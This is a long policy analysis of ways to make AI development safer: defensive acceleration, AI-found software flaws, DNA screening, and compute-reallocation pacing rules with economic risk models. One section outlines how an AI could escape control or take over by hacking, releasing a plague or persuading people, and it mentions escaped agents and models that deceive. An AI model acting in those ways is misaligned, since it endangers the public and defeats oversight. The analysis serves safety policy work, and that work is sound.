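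In an open letter to other AI researchers in October 2026, Bengio (2026) still wrote "We need to slow down" and that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. He said he had never been more confident that there was a path to AI under human control, but that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people. He also doubted that governments would regulate enough in time, even though the companies were asking for regulation.

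His position therefore combines new technology with restraint. Slowing frontier development would give LawZero time to build and test its system before much more capable agents arrive. Regulation could then create demand for that system by requiring an independent monitor or restricting autonomous general systems. If the system worked as a substitute, such rules would also be easier to pass, because businesses could obey them and still use powerful AI. Be Giant makes a related technical argument that regulation alone cannot provide a way to build a controllable system.

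Bengio's plan depends on a slowdown that he doubts governments will bring about. His letter asks researchers who put safety first to leave frontier companies, which could provide LawZero with staff and perhaps slow its competitors. He acknowledges that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. If mostly safety researchers left, the companies might continue at almost the same speed with fewer people looking for dangers. The companies would be more likely to slow down if many capability researchers left, but those researchers may be the least likely to accept his argument.

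## Building defences against harmful uses of AI

Defensive technology can protect people even if no AI developer changes its product, which makes it attractive to anyone who doubts that companies will slow down or switch to a safer design. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen comparing it to fire safety. Societies mostly deal with fire through building materials, surveillance and institutions, rather than by restricting matches. Nielsen's example is the fire code, which is expensive and unpopular. It is also a law, so a defence can also be a regulation.

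### Buterin's case for defensive acceleration

The best-known programme of this kind is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) lists four kinds of defence. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war. Biological defence includes air filters, cheap tests and vaccines.

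The other two are cyber defence and information defence, which differ in how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Reasonable people agree that a thief who breaks into a bank account is an attacker, but they often disagree about whether a political post is misleading. Buterin likes handling such disputes with tools like Community Notes on the social network X, which favours corrections that users across the political spectrum approve of.

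In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wants defences that need no central authority, partly because the authority can itself be a source of danger. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. He also thinks that free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that people are more likely to end up ruled by whoever is strong enough to protect them where attack is easy.

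He also doubts that the public would trust anyone with a monopoly on advanced AI. In 2023 he ran nine small social media polls, asking whether people would prefer one organisation to have a ten-year head start or everyone to wait ten years. A majority chose the delay in every poll. Respondents chose to take part, so the polls are weak evidence of wider public opinion.

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling was that strong AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone could build these defences. In response, he set out two kinds of regulation he could support. One is liability, starting with the people who use AI, because they decide what it does. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that offer or develop the AI. He also suggested holding owners liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which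 would give them a reason to secure it.

If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI machine could contain a chip that stops it unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army.

Any one of the three bodies could stop all the machines by refusing to sign, which is a lot of central authority for a programme that tries to avoid it. The scheme also works only on machines that have the chip, so manufacturers would have to start installing it years before an emergency. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. They are meant to gain time to build defences.

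Buterin's newest statement, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), is mostly about who should control AI. He rejects a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available, in which safety-minded companies build the most powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as openly racing for dominance. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also calls in the essay for wider defensive capacity and broader access to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Broader access would weaken monopolies but also help attackers.

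### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Defenders have more experience using AI in software than in any other area. Someone has to find a flaw and report it to the program's maintainers, who then write a repair that every user has to install.

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. The US military research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and in the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems together found 54 of 63 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). Systems in the semifinal a year earlier found 37% and repaired 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152.

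These totals combine the work of all seven teams, so no single system necessarily did as well. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. But the systems found real flaws too, so they could do more than find planted ones, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

Reporting software flaws is harder to speed up because a maintainer has to decide whether each report is genuine. Many maintainers are volunteers, and AI makes it easy to send them convincing but false reports. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used by a huge number of devices, stopped paying for reports of flaws in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless ones. A report is much quicker to check if it includes a working demonstration of the flaw, which AI can also produce.

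AI companies have tried to help by giving defenders their strongest models early. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In February OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives greater access to security professionals who prove their identity.

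When Anthropic announced Glasswing, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. This was partly because many of the discoveries were recent, but it also suggests that repair had become the bottleneck. AI can write a repair in minutes, but a maintainer has to check that it does not break something else. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicted that AI would find flaws faster than people could fix them, making attacks far more common.

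Installation is often the slowest step, and AI makes a delay more dangerous by helping attackers work backwards from the published repair:

days exposed = days until the owner installs the repair − days attackers need to build an attack from it.

Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a software repair, and attackers need 20 days to learn to exploit the flaw. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, even if AI also helped the maintainers write the repair. To get back to 10 days of exposure, the hospital would have to install repairs within 11 days.

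Rushing to patch software has its own risks. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, but the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That explanation covers only one of the outages, so the outages are weak evidence about the danger of patching in general.

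Replacing the world's encryption will be a much larger job. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in early December that eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards agency published its first standards for this in 2024, but organisations still have to find the old encryption in their systems and replace it.

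A government that wants better cyber defence should therefore spend much of its money on the later steps. It could pay maintainers to check reports, or help hospitals test patches and replace equipment that no longer receives them. Holding owners liable, as Buterin proposes, would also encourage them to install patches faster, but a small clinic might be unable to pay for either the upgrade or the damages. Liability would work better for such clinics if the government paid for some of their upgrades.

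### When defensive tools help attackers

A tool that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its maintainers use AI to find and repair 90. An attacker with an equally good but independent tool would find about nine of the remaining ten, and one may be enough to break in. If the attacker used the same model as the maintainers, it might miss most of the flaws it missed the first time, and so find far fewer than nine.

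Defenders therefore benefit from searching first, which is the main argument for early access. They also have some lasting advantages. A company can search its own code before releasing it, while outsiders often cannot see the code. Each repair protects every user who installs it. The balance could favour defence in the long run, because programs contain a limited number of flaws and maintainers can remove them for good, though new code brings new ones.

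The head start from early access lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, and it helps only people who install the repairs before then. Early access also conflicts with Buterin's wish for defences that do not depend on a central authority, because an AI company decides which defenders to trust. The company may leave out a volunteer who maintains an obscure but important program. Giving everyone access at once would solve that problem but remove the head start.

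Funders can avoid part of this dilemma by choosing defences that are little use in an attack. An air filter cannot spread a disease, and a mathematical proof that a program lacks a certain kind of error does not help anyone exploit that error. Buterin sees tools for living without long supply chains in the same way. Models that find software flaws and research that creates dangerous viruses to design vaccines against them need more care.

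### DNA screening, detection and vaccines

In biology, defenders can intervene before an attacker has a weapon. Laboratories commonly order DNA by sending a sequence to a company that makes it, and Buterin noted in 2023 that the DNA could arrive within five days. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering anything that matches.

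AI can weaken this defence by designing proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that such redesigned toxins could get past commercial screening software. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, but suppliers still had to install the update.

Even perfect screening software cannot stop an order placed with a DNA supplier that does not use it. If 19 of 20 suppliers screen their orders, a well-informed attacker will go to the twentieth. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments. Attackers would still have had to assemble the virus, which takes skill, but the test showed how little protection voluntary screening gave.

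DNA suppliers have a financial reason not to screen carefully. Screening costs money and delays orders, while most of its benefit goes to people who never buy DNA. A 2024 US policy gave suppliers a reason to screen by requiring federally funded scientists to buy from those that do, but it did not apply to privately funded buyers. A law covering every supplier, as well as the makers of machines that print DNA in customers' own laboratories, would leave fewer ways to get unscreened DNA, though attackers could still order from countries without such a law.

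DNA screening is a case where redirected development needs regulation. Public money can produce better screening software, but a supplier that loses business by using it may do so only if the law requires it. Buterin is wary of going much further. In March 2026 he warned that politically enforced biosafety limits could eventually lead to a ban on open-source AI, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* (2026). Screening DNA orders does not require such a ban, because it controls the physical material rather than the AI model.

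If a dangerous virus spreads anyway, early detection and clean air can slow it. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out within two months. Monitoring finds it early, filters clean the air in most buildings, and 60% of people wear masks when a pocket device detects the virus and stay home if they are infected.

His story gives no full calculation, but a simple one shows how such measures could combine. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Filters halve that number, and the 60% of people who take precautions each pass on two thirds less. Then

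new infections per case = 3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.9.

Each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, so the outbreak shrinks, even though neither measure would have been enough alone. If each infected person normally infected six others, the same measures would leave 1.8 new infections per case, and the outbreak would grow.

Slowing the spread gives researchers time to make a vaccine. Buterin hopes that people worldwide could have one within a month of a pandemic starting. AI could shorten the design stage, but Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. US regulators authorised the vaccine that December, and most of the time in between went on trials and production. Public money would probably save more time if spent in advance on factories and trial networks than on faster design.

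The delay matters because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, a vaccine delayed by 30 days arrives when there are 64 times as many cases.

### The objection that defence must work in every domain

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants the world to be able to halt dangerous AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they argue that a defensive strategy has to block every type of weapon capable of causing a catastrophe. They call this "a very strong requirement" and expect some weapons, including biological ones, to be much easier to make than to defend against.

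Suppose there are five such dangers and the defence against each has an independent 95% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is only 77%. If four of the defences improved to 99% but the fifth, against engineered viruses, had a 50% chance, the chance of all five holding would be 48%, and spending more on the other four could never raise it above 50%.

Countries cannot reliably block nuclear weapons, so they have so far relied on fear of retaliation to deter their use. Barnett and Scher point out that the threat of retaliation does not work on suicidal terrorists, who might also obtain advanced AI. It also works poorly against biological weapons because, as Buterin notes, someone can release a virus without anyone knowing who made it.

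Buterin has replied that strong defences in some areas can compensate for a weak defence in another. Cannons, for example, made castles much less useful but did not clearly give attackers the advantage in warfare as a whole. This is reasonable for wars between states, where an army that loses its castles can defend itself in other ways. It is much less convincing for engineered viruses, since secure computers do not protect someone already infected.

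A better reply is that defence can be worthwhile without being sufficient. Defence has to succeed everywhere only if a plan relies on it alone. A vaccine that halves the deaths from an attack is valuable even if other dangers remain. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks. Their argument is strongest against using it as a reason to let AI development continue without restrictions.

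Barnett and Scher also suggest improving the strategy by controlling the supply chains of dangerous technologies, for example through DNA screening. Such controls would reduce the number of attacks that vaccines and filters have to stop, but they expect the controls to require much more government involvement. A version of d/acc that meets their objection would therefore look less like an alternative to regulation.

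Past experience gives d/acc some support, though less than Buterin suggests. He argues that new technology often solves the problems older technology caused, as long as people make a deliberate effort, and gives air pollution and ozone damage as examples. But the ozone effort included an international agreement to restrict the chemicals responsible. People also lived with both problems for decades while they worked on solutions, whereas a fast-moving engineered pandemic might leave no time for a second attempt.

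### AI that escapes human control

Most of these defences apply whether the attacker is a person or an AI. Buterin suggests three ways an AI could take over the world: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or distrust one another. Cyber, biological and information defence would each make one of these harder. Hugging Face's success in stopping OpenAI's escaped agents is modest evidence for this view.

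The comparison becomes less reassuring as AI becomes more capable. Defenders have to anticipate an attacker's route, and an AI much more intelligent than they are might find one that nobody had considered. If companies and governments had already given the AI control of important systems, it might not need to attack them, and secure software would do little to stop it because its access would be authorised.

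Defenders also increasingly rely on AI. If a hospital uses one company's model to find and fix software flaws and watch for intruders, a hidden problem with that model could disable all these protections at once. Using models from several developers would help, but not if their training had given them the same weakness. Checks that do not require trust in any AI, such as a simple program that verifies a proof, would be more dependable, although they cover only what somebody has managed to specify.

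Defences designed for rivals of similar strength could also fail if one AI system suddenly became much more capable than the others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if all AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate, the balance of power stays the same. If one has a capability of 10 and another 8, both can double and the first will still be only 25% ahead. But if the first makes a discovery that multiplies its capability by 100, it jumps to 1,000 while the other remains at 8.

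This is why Buterin does not rely on defence alone. In 2023 he proposed building AI as tools that work closely with people, and eventually connecting people to AI through brain implants. ForkLog reported that in February 2026 he criticised a developer who described creating an agent that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself. Buterin objected that putting more distance between people and AI makes human feedback less effective, and warned that the danger would grow as AI became more powerful.

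Buterin's emergency limit on compute also brings him closer to his critics than the name "defensive acceleration" suggests. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development, and Buterin's weekly signatures could be part of one. They disagree mainly about how long a halt would need to last. Buterin has in mind a year or two to strengthen defences, while Barnett and Scher think learning to develop advanced AI safely could take decades. If they are right, continuing development would still be unsafe long after a two-year halt ended, even with better vaccines and software.

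## Moving computing power from capability research to safety research

Buterin's emergency limit would leave most of the world's AI chips idle. A government could instead let companies keep using their chips but require them to shift some from capability research, which improves what AI models can do, to safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. This would use regulation to redirect development inside the companies that build frontier models.

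Moving compute to safety research can involve much larger sums than grant programmes do. If Anthropic's compute commitments come to $80 billion a year, 5% of that is $4 billion, four times a generous estimate of what outside funders spend on AI safety. Managers can also reassign chips much faster than funders can persuade scientists to change fields, though researchers still need safety work worth running on them.

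### Four ways to pace AI development

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to "pace", or slow, frontier AI. About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with four tentative proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The group expects AI to improve very quickly once AI can do most AI research.

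| Option | Example | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Compute floors | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What each computing job is for, and whether the safety work is published |
| Lag on research models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models are doing AI research |
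| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

A pause is the easiest option to enforce, and the AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap while the government prepares something better. Some capability work would still continue, since companies could stockpile data for later training and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

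In the project's example, compute floors would leave 5% of compute for capability research. A company could get around the floors by selling computing time to another firm, having it generate training data and buying the data back, so an inspector would have to check that the customers were real. The project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. It would also give auditors nearly the same access as employees.

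The lag would slow development most when models were improving fastest, because a nine-month-old model would then be furthest behind. The inspector's job is harder here because much AI research is ordinary programming, so somebody would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

The risk ceiling is the only option that limits the danger directly. In August the project called it the best guess at an ideal system, because a company could meet it by choosing a safer design as well as by slowing down. But under the proposed ceiling of 1% per month, three companies that each ran the maximum risk for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. The project compares its ceiling with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It proposes 1% only because it thinks even this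 might be very hard to achieve.

Estimates of such a risk are also subjective. Companies would press assessors for favourable answers, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. By the end of November, the project's own blog had published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), which argues against a closely related approach in which auditors stop a company that cannot show that its model is safe. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors under pressure might then approve dangerous models on weak grounds.

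Compute is easier to count. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that governments then limit the share used for capability research. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed compute goes to customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, though they think a year would probably not be enough.

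Some people do not accept that governments should slow AI at all. IFP, a US think tank, finds some evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but says its effects and risks are less well understood. It supports preparing for pacing but warns that "pacing" is a vague term and that any decision to slow AI has downsides.

### What companies would do with the time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the main argument that a delay would be useful in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not deceive people or act on their own in any serious way. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two spent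 on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, a view that fits the commercial interests of a company selling frontier models. But he proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. This is a short version of the AI Futures Project's lag, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

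Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. By the same model, postponing a single large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. What a rule delays therefore matters as much as the length of the delay. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe.

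### Gan's model of an AI company

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models these arguments mathematically. Gan imagines a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with 45% of compute serving customers, 50% going to capability research and 5% to safety research. Total compute doubles every six months.

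Capability improves according to

speed of progress = research ability of the current model × √(compute used for capability research).

Better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Because research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, halving the compute for capability research slows it by only about 29%. The period would then end in month 22 instead of month 18, since the company's compute keeps growing while the research proceeds more slowly.

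Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge:

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)).

Gan measures knowledge by how much it reduces risk, and every 0.69 units halves all later risk. Half of the usual learning comes from watching a company's models at work, which needs no special compute. The other half depends on safety compute, with diminishing returns, so moving all of a company's compute into safety research, 20 times the usual amount, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. Adding compute therefore has a fairly weak effect in this model, and time matters more.

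The danger at any moment is

risk rate = (risk per month + risk per advance × speed of progress) × e^(−knowledge).

Risk per month comes from using a model of a given ability, which has repeated chances to escape control. Risk per advance comes from training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Slowing down increases the total risk from use, because the company spends longer with each model, but it doesn't change the risk from each advance unless researchers learn something in the meantime.

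Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model carries a 1% risk per month and training its successor carries a 4% risk. A company that waits two months before training the successor runs a total risk of roughly 2 + 4 = 6%. If it waits four months and learns nothing, the total is 4 + 4 = 8%. If what it learns in the two extra months halves the risk of training the successor, the total is 4 + 2 = 6%, the same as if it had waited only two months. The longer wait reduces overall risk if the same knowledge also makes later advances safer.

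Slowing down can therefore raise the risk of catastrophe. Gan's example gives results for the case where nothing were learned from safety research. In that case, compute floors that caused a one-year delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points, because it prolongs the last and most dangerous stages. A one-year pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points, because compute would keep growing during the pause and the company would later get through the dangerous stages faster. The result for the pause depends on the doubtful assumption that rushing an advance does not make it more dangerous.

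### The inputs are judgments

Most of the important inputs here come from an example that the AI Futures Project made up to illustrate its risk ceiling. It supposed that full-speed development would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that good regulation could reduce that chance to about 40%. None of the inputs is a measurement of how dangerous AI is or how well safety research works.

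Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research must be. Each month of ordinary safety work has to remove 8.3% of all later risk, which leaves about 36% after a year. Nobody knows whether the true figure is 8%, 1% or close to zero. Because Gan assumes that safety research works, the model is not evidence that it does, but it can be used to compare the effects of different rules under that assumption.

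### How many halvings a ceiling needs

Gan asks whether a government can keep the risk below a ceiling without letting development fall too far behind schedule. The ceiling is a combined risk rate of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6% each, and no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan bases the 12-month limit on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if US development halted.

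Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model in use would carry a risk rate of 2.82 a month, which means about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. Safety research has to reduce that to the ceiling:

2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57, which takes 5.84 halvings, because 2^5.84 ≈ 57.

With all compute in safety research, knowledge grows by 0.236 a month. Each halving needs 0.693 of knowledge, so it takes 0.693 / 0.236 = 2.94 months. The total is

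5.84 halvings × 2.94 months = 17.2 months.

Development may last 18 + 12 = 30 months, which is long enough for the halvings, since they take 17.2 months at the productivity Gan assumes for safety research. At half that productivity they would take 34.4 months, which is too long. If productivity were below 17.2 / 30, or 57%, of what Gan assumes, no rule would allow both promises to be kept.

This calculation is generous, because a company that put all its compute into safety research could never build the final model. It also leaves out the risk of the advances themselves. A government that fails the test therefore can't keep its promises, though passing doesn't prove that it can.

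Even if the ceiling holds, a risk that stayed at the ceiling rate of 0.0492 per month for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The policies Gan considers do much better only because their risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

A ceiling also makes the delay unpredictable. A company that slowed down whenever it reached Gan's ceiling would fall 25 months behind if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months behind if it were a quarter as productive. Compute floors cause a predictable delay, but how much they reduce risk is uncertain. Gan tested both policies under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Floors lowered the chance of catastrophe under all ten, by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point decrease to a 24-point increase. Floors therefore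 look more dependable for a government that knows little about safety research.

### Learning first

In the first year of Gan's safest policy, the company uses all its compute for safety research, and capability does not improve. It then develops its models at the original speed, one year late. Because its total compute has quadrupled by then, this takes 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and the other 87.5% stays in safety research.

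This keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at that threshold and 2% at the full assumed productivity. However, customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all of the value of the company's services over two years, but only 13% over five years, because most of the value comes at the end, when the models and the supply of compute are both far better.

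A company without customers would also have no sales for two and a half years. Gan assumes that its compute keeps doubling every six months anyway, so somebody else would have to pay for it. It looks more realistic for the company to spend seven and a half months on safety alone, then give 21% of its compute to capability research and split the rest fairly evenly between safety and customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of five years' services, or about half of the first two years' services. This plan also leaves an 8% risk, but only if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

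Both versions rely on early lessons still applying to much stronger models. If half of that knowledge no longer applied, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes for either version to work.

That assumption also affects when to slow down. The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late, when smarter AI can help with the research. Gan finds that a one-year safety pause should come at the start if early knowledge lasts, even if stronger models make safety research three times as productive. If stronger models have that effect and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is about nine months in, but waiting that long lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%. In that case, a one-year pause would not keep the risk below Gan's ceiling whenever it started, since even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months.

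### Taking compute from customers or from capability research

A government unwilling to delay AI could still require more safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model to examine where the additional compute should come from. In the main example, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of average service.

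If the company raises its safety share from 5% to 14.8% and keeps it there, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it does more of the safety work early, the chance falls to 51%. This schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its final level. Early work protects against all the later risks. It also takes less away from customers, because the models are weaker then and there is less compute to give up. A simpler schedule that changes the shares only once lowers the chance to 52%.

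| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year services lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | None | None |
| Constant safety share of 14.8% | 58% | 0.4% | None |
| Front-loaded safety work | 51% | 0.4% | None |
| Learning first, cheaper version | 8% | 4.1% | 7.5 months |
| Learning first, all spare compute to safety | 2% (8% if safety research is 69% as productive) | 13% | 12 months |

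For readers who find 75% implausible, Gan repeats the front-loaded calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the chance falls to 14%. This result provides less independent support than it seems to, because Gan also lowers the assumed effect of a pause from 40% to 10%, and safety research is about equally productive in both cases.

Letting the company cut capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more point at this budget. But the best source of compute depends on how the company divides it now. Gan starts with half the compute in capability research. If the share were above 64%, moving a little compute out of capability research would slow it less, and the company would give up less for the same reduction in risk than if it took compute from customers.

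Real companies may be past that point. According to Gan, Anthropic's registration statement implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research could still be below 64%. The result also depends on whether customers could use the chips that capability research eventually frees. If they couldn't, finishing early would be worth less to them, and some compute should move out of capability research even at the lower share.

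### What more safety research would buy

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from Anthropic, where AI agents worked as safety researchers. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that the agents reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. Companies can run such agents on any chips they have, so a rule that moved compute to safety research could produce results before universities train more people.

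The researchers already knew how to measure these failures, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again. Choosing what to study is harder, and the evidence that models can do it is much weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for a coin toss. Newer models did not improve on this when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored close to chance, and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

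More compute might therefore help solve many well-defined problems, but people would still have to decide which problems mattered. If a shortage of those people limited progress, raising safety research's share of compute from 5% to 25% would achieve less than one would expect from the square root in Gan's equation.

It is also unclear how far the solutions carry over. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was writing about new situations and Gan's assumption is about successive models, but a method that fails in a new situation with today's model is a poor candidate for protecting a much stronger one. Gan's results for cases where knowledge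 fades are probably a better guide than the 8%.

Amodei could reply that an additional year would let researchers study problems like poor generalization, now that models are good enough to show them. That is a reason to try slowing down, but a government could not use it to decide how long the slowdown should last.

### Safety work that also advances capability

Some research improves both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions more accurately, for example, makes it easier to control and also makes it a better product. A company could therefore meet a minimum requirement for safety research by relabelling work it wanted to do anyway, much as scientists can reword a project to fit a grant. Outsiders would find this hard to challenge because the company knows far more about its own research than they do.

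The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute, so that auditors do not have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and then give the results to its competitors. The minimum share would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if it all went to capability research, and rise to perhaps 25% once the system seemed to work.

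The project acknowledges that publication has drawbacks. Companies would keep their most valuable code out of any experiment they had to publish, so they might learn less about their real models. The project would let auditors approve exceptions, but this brings back some of the judgments that publication was meant to avoid. If a safety project happens to produce a capability advance, publishing it removes only the company's private advantage, because every competitor gets the advance too.

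The project assumes in its forecasts that the safety research required by a 25% floor would advance capability as much as using another 5% of compute for capability research. That could weaken the rule considerably. Under Gan's square-root formula, cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 5% would reduce its speed to 32% of the original. If safety research contributed the equivalent of another 5%, the speed would be 45% of the original.

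Gan finds that this overlap matters more to a regulator than uncertainty about how productive safety research is. An uninformed regulator who sets fixed shares ends up with at most 0.15 points more risk than a well-informed one if safety work does not advance capability, but up to 5.9 points more if it does. In the second case, customers get better models sooner, so they could have given up more compute for safety at the same overall cost, and the uninformed regulator has set the safety share too low. The comparison covers only the 13 versions of safety research that Gan tested, but it suggests that auditors should study what safety projects contribute to later models.

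### Companies' pledges

Companies have made voluntary promises of this kind before. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on making superintelligence safe. In May 2024 it disbanded the team responsible. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received close to the promised amount.

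The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had already secured. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of this year's total will be only 2.5% of the total three years from now. A floor set as a share of each year's compute avoids this problem because it grows with the company.

Gan cites a figure of about 6% for the share of Anthropic's research compute that goes to safety, but it covers a single week in 2026. Verified disclosures every few months, as Larsen and Dean propose, would show whether that week was typical. They would also help a government decide where to set a minimum, since a 5% requirement might change almost nothing at a company already close to that level.

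## Why one economic model calls for both a tax and a research subsidy

A government that sets a minimum share for safety research orders companies to change what they work on. It can also change what is profitable by taxing harmful products, subsidising research on safer ones, or doing both. Economists have studied this choice most closely for climate change, where the tax falls on carbon and the subsidy goes to clean energy. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues conclude that a government should use both. A tax acts on existing products, as regulation does, and a research subsidy redirects development, so their model is a fairly direct economic argument for combining incremental regulation with redirected development.

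"Directed technical change" means that profit influences which technologies researchers improve. For example, makers of air conditioners mostly made them cheaper when energy prices were stable, but made them more efficient after oil prices jumped.

### How scientists choose between clean and dirty research

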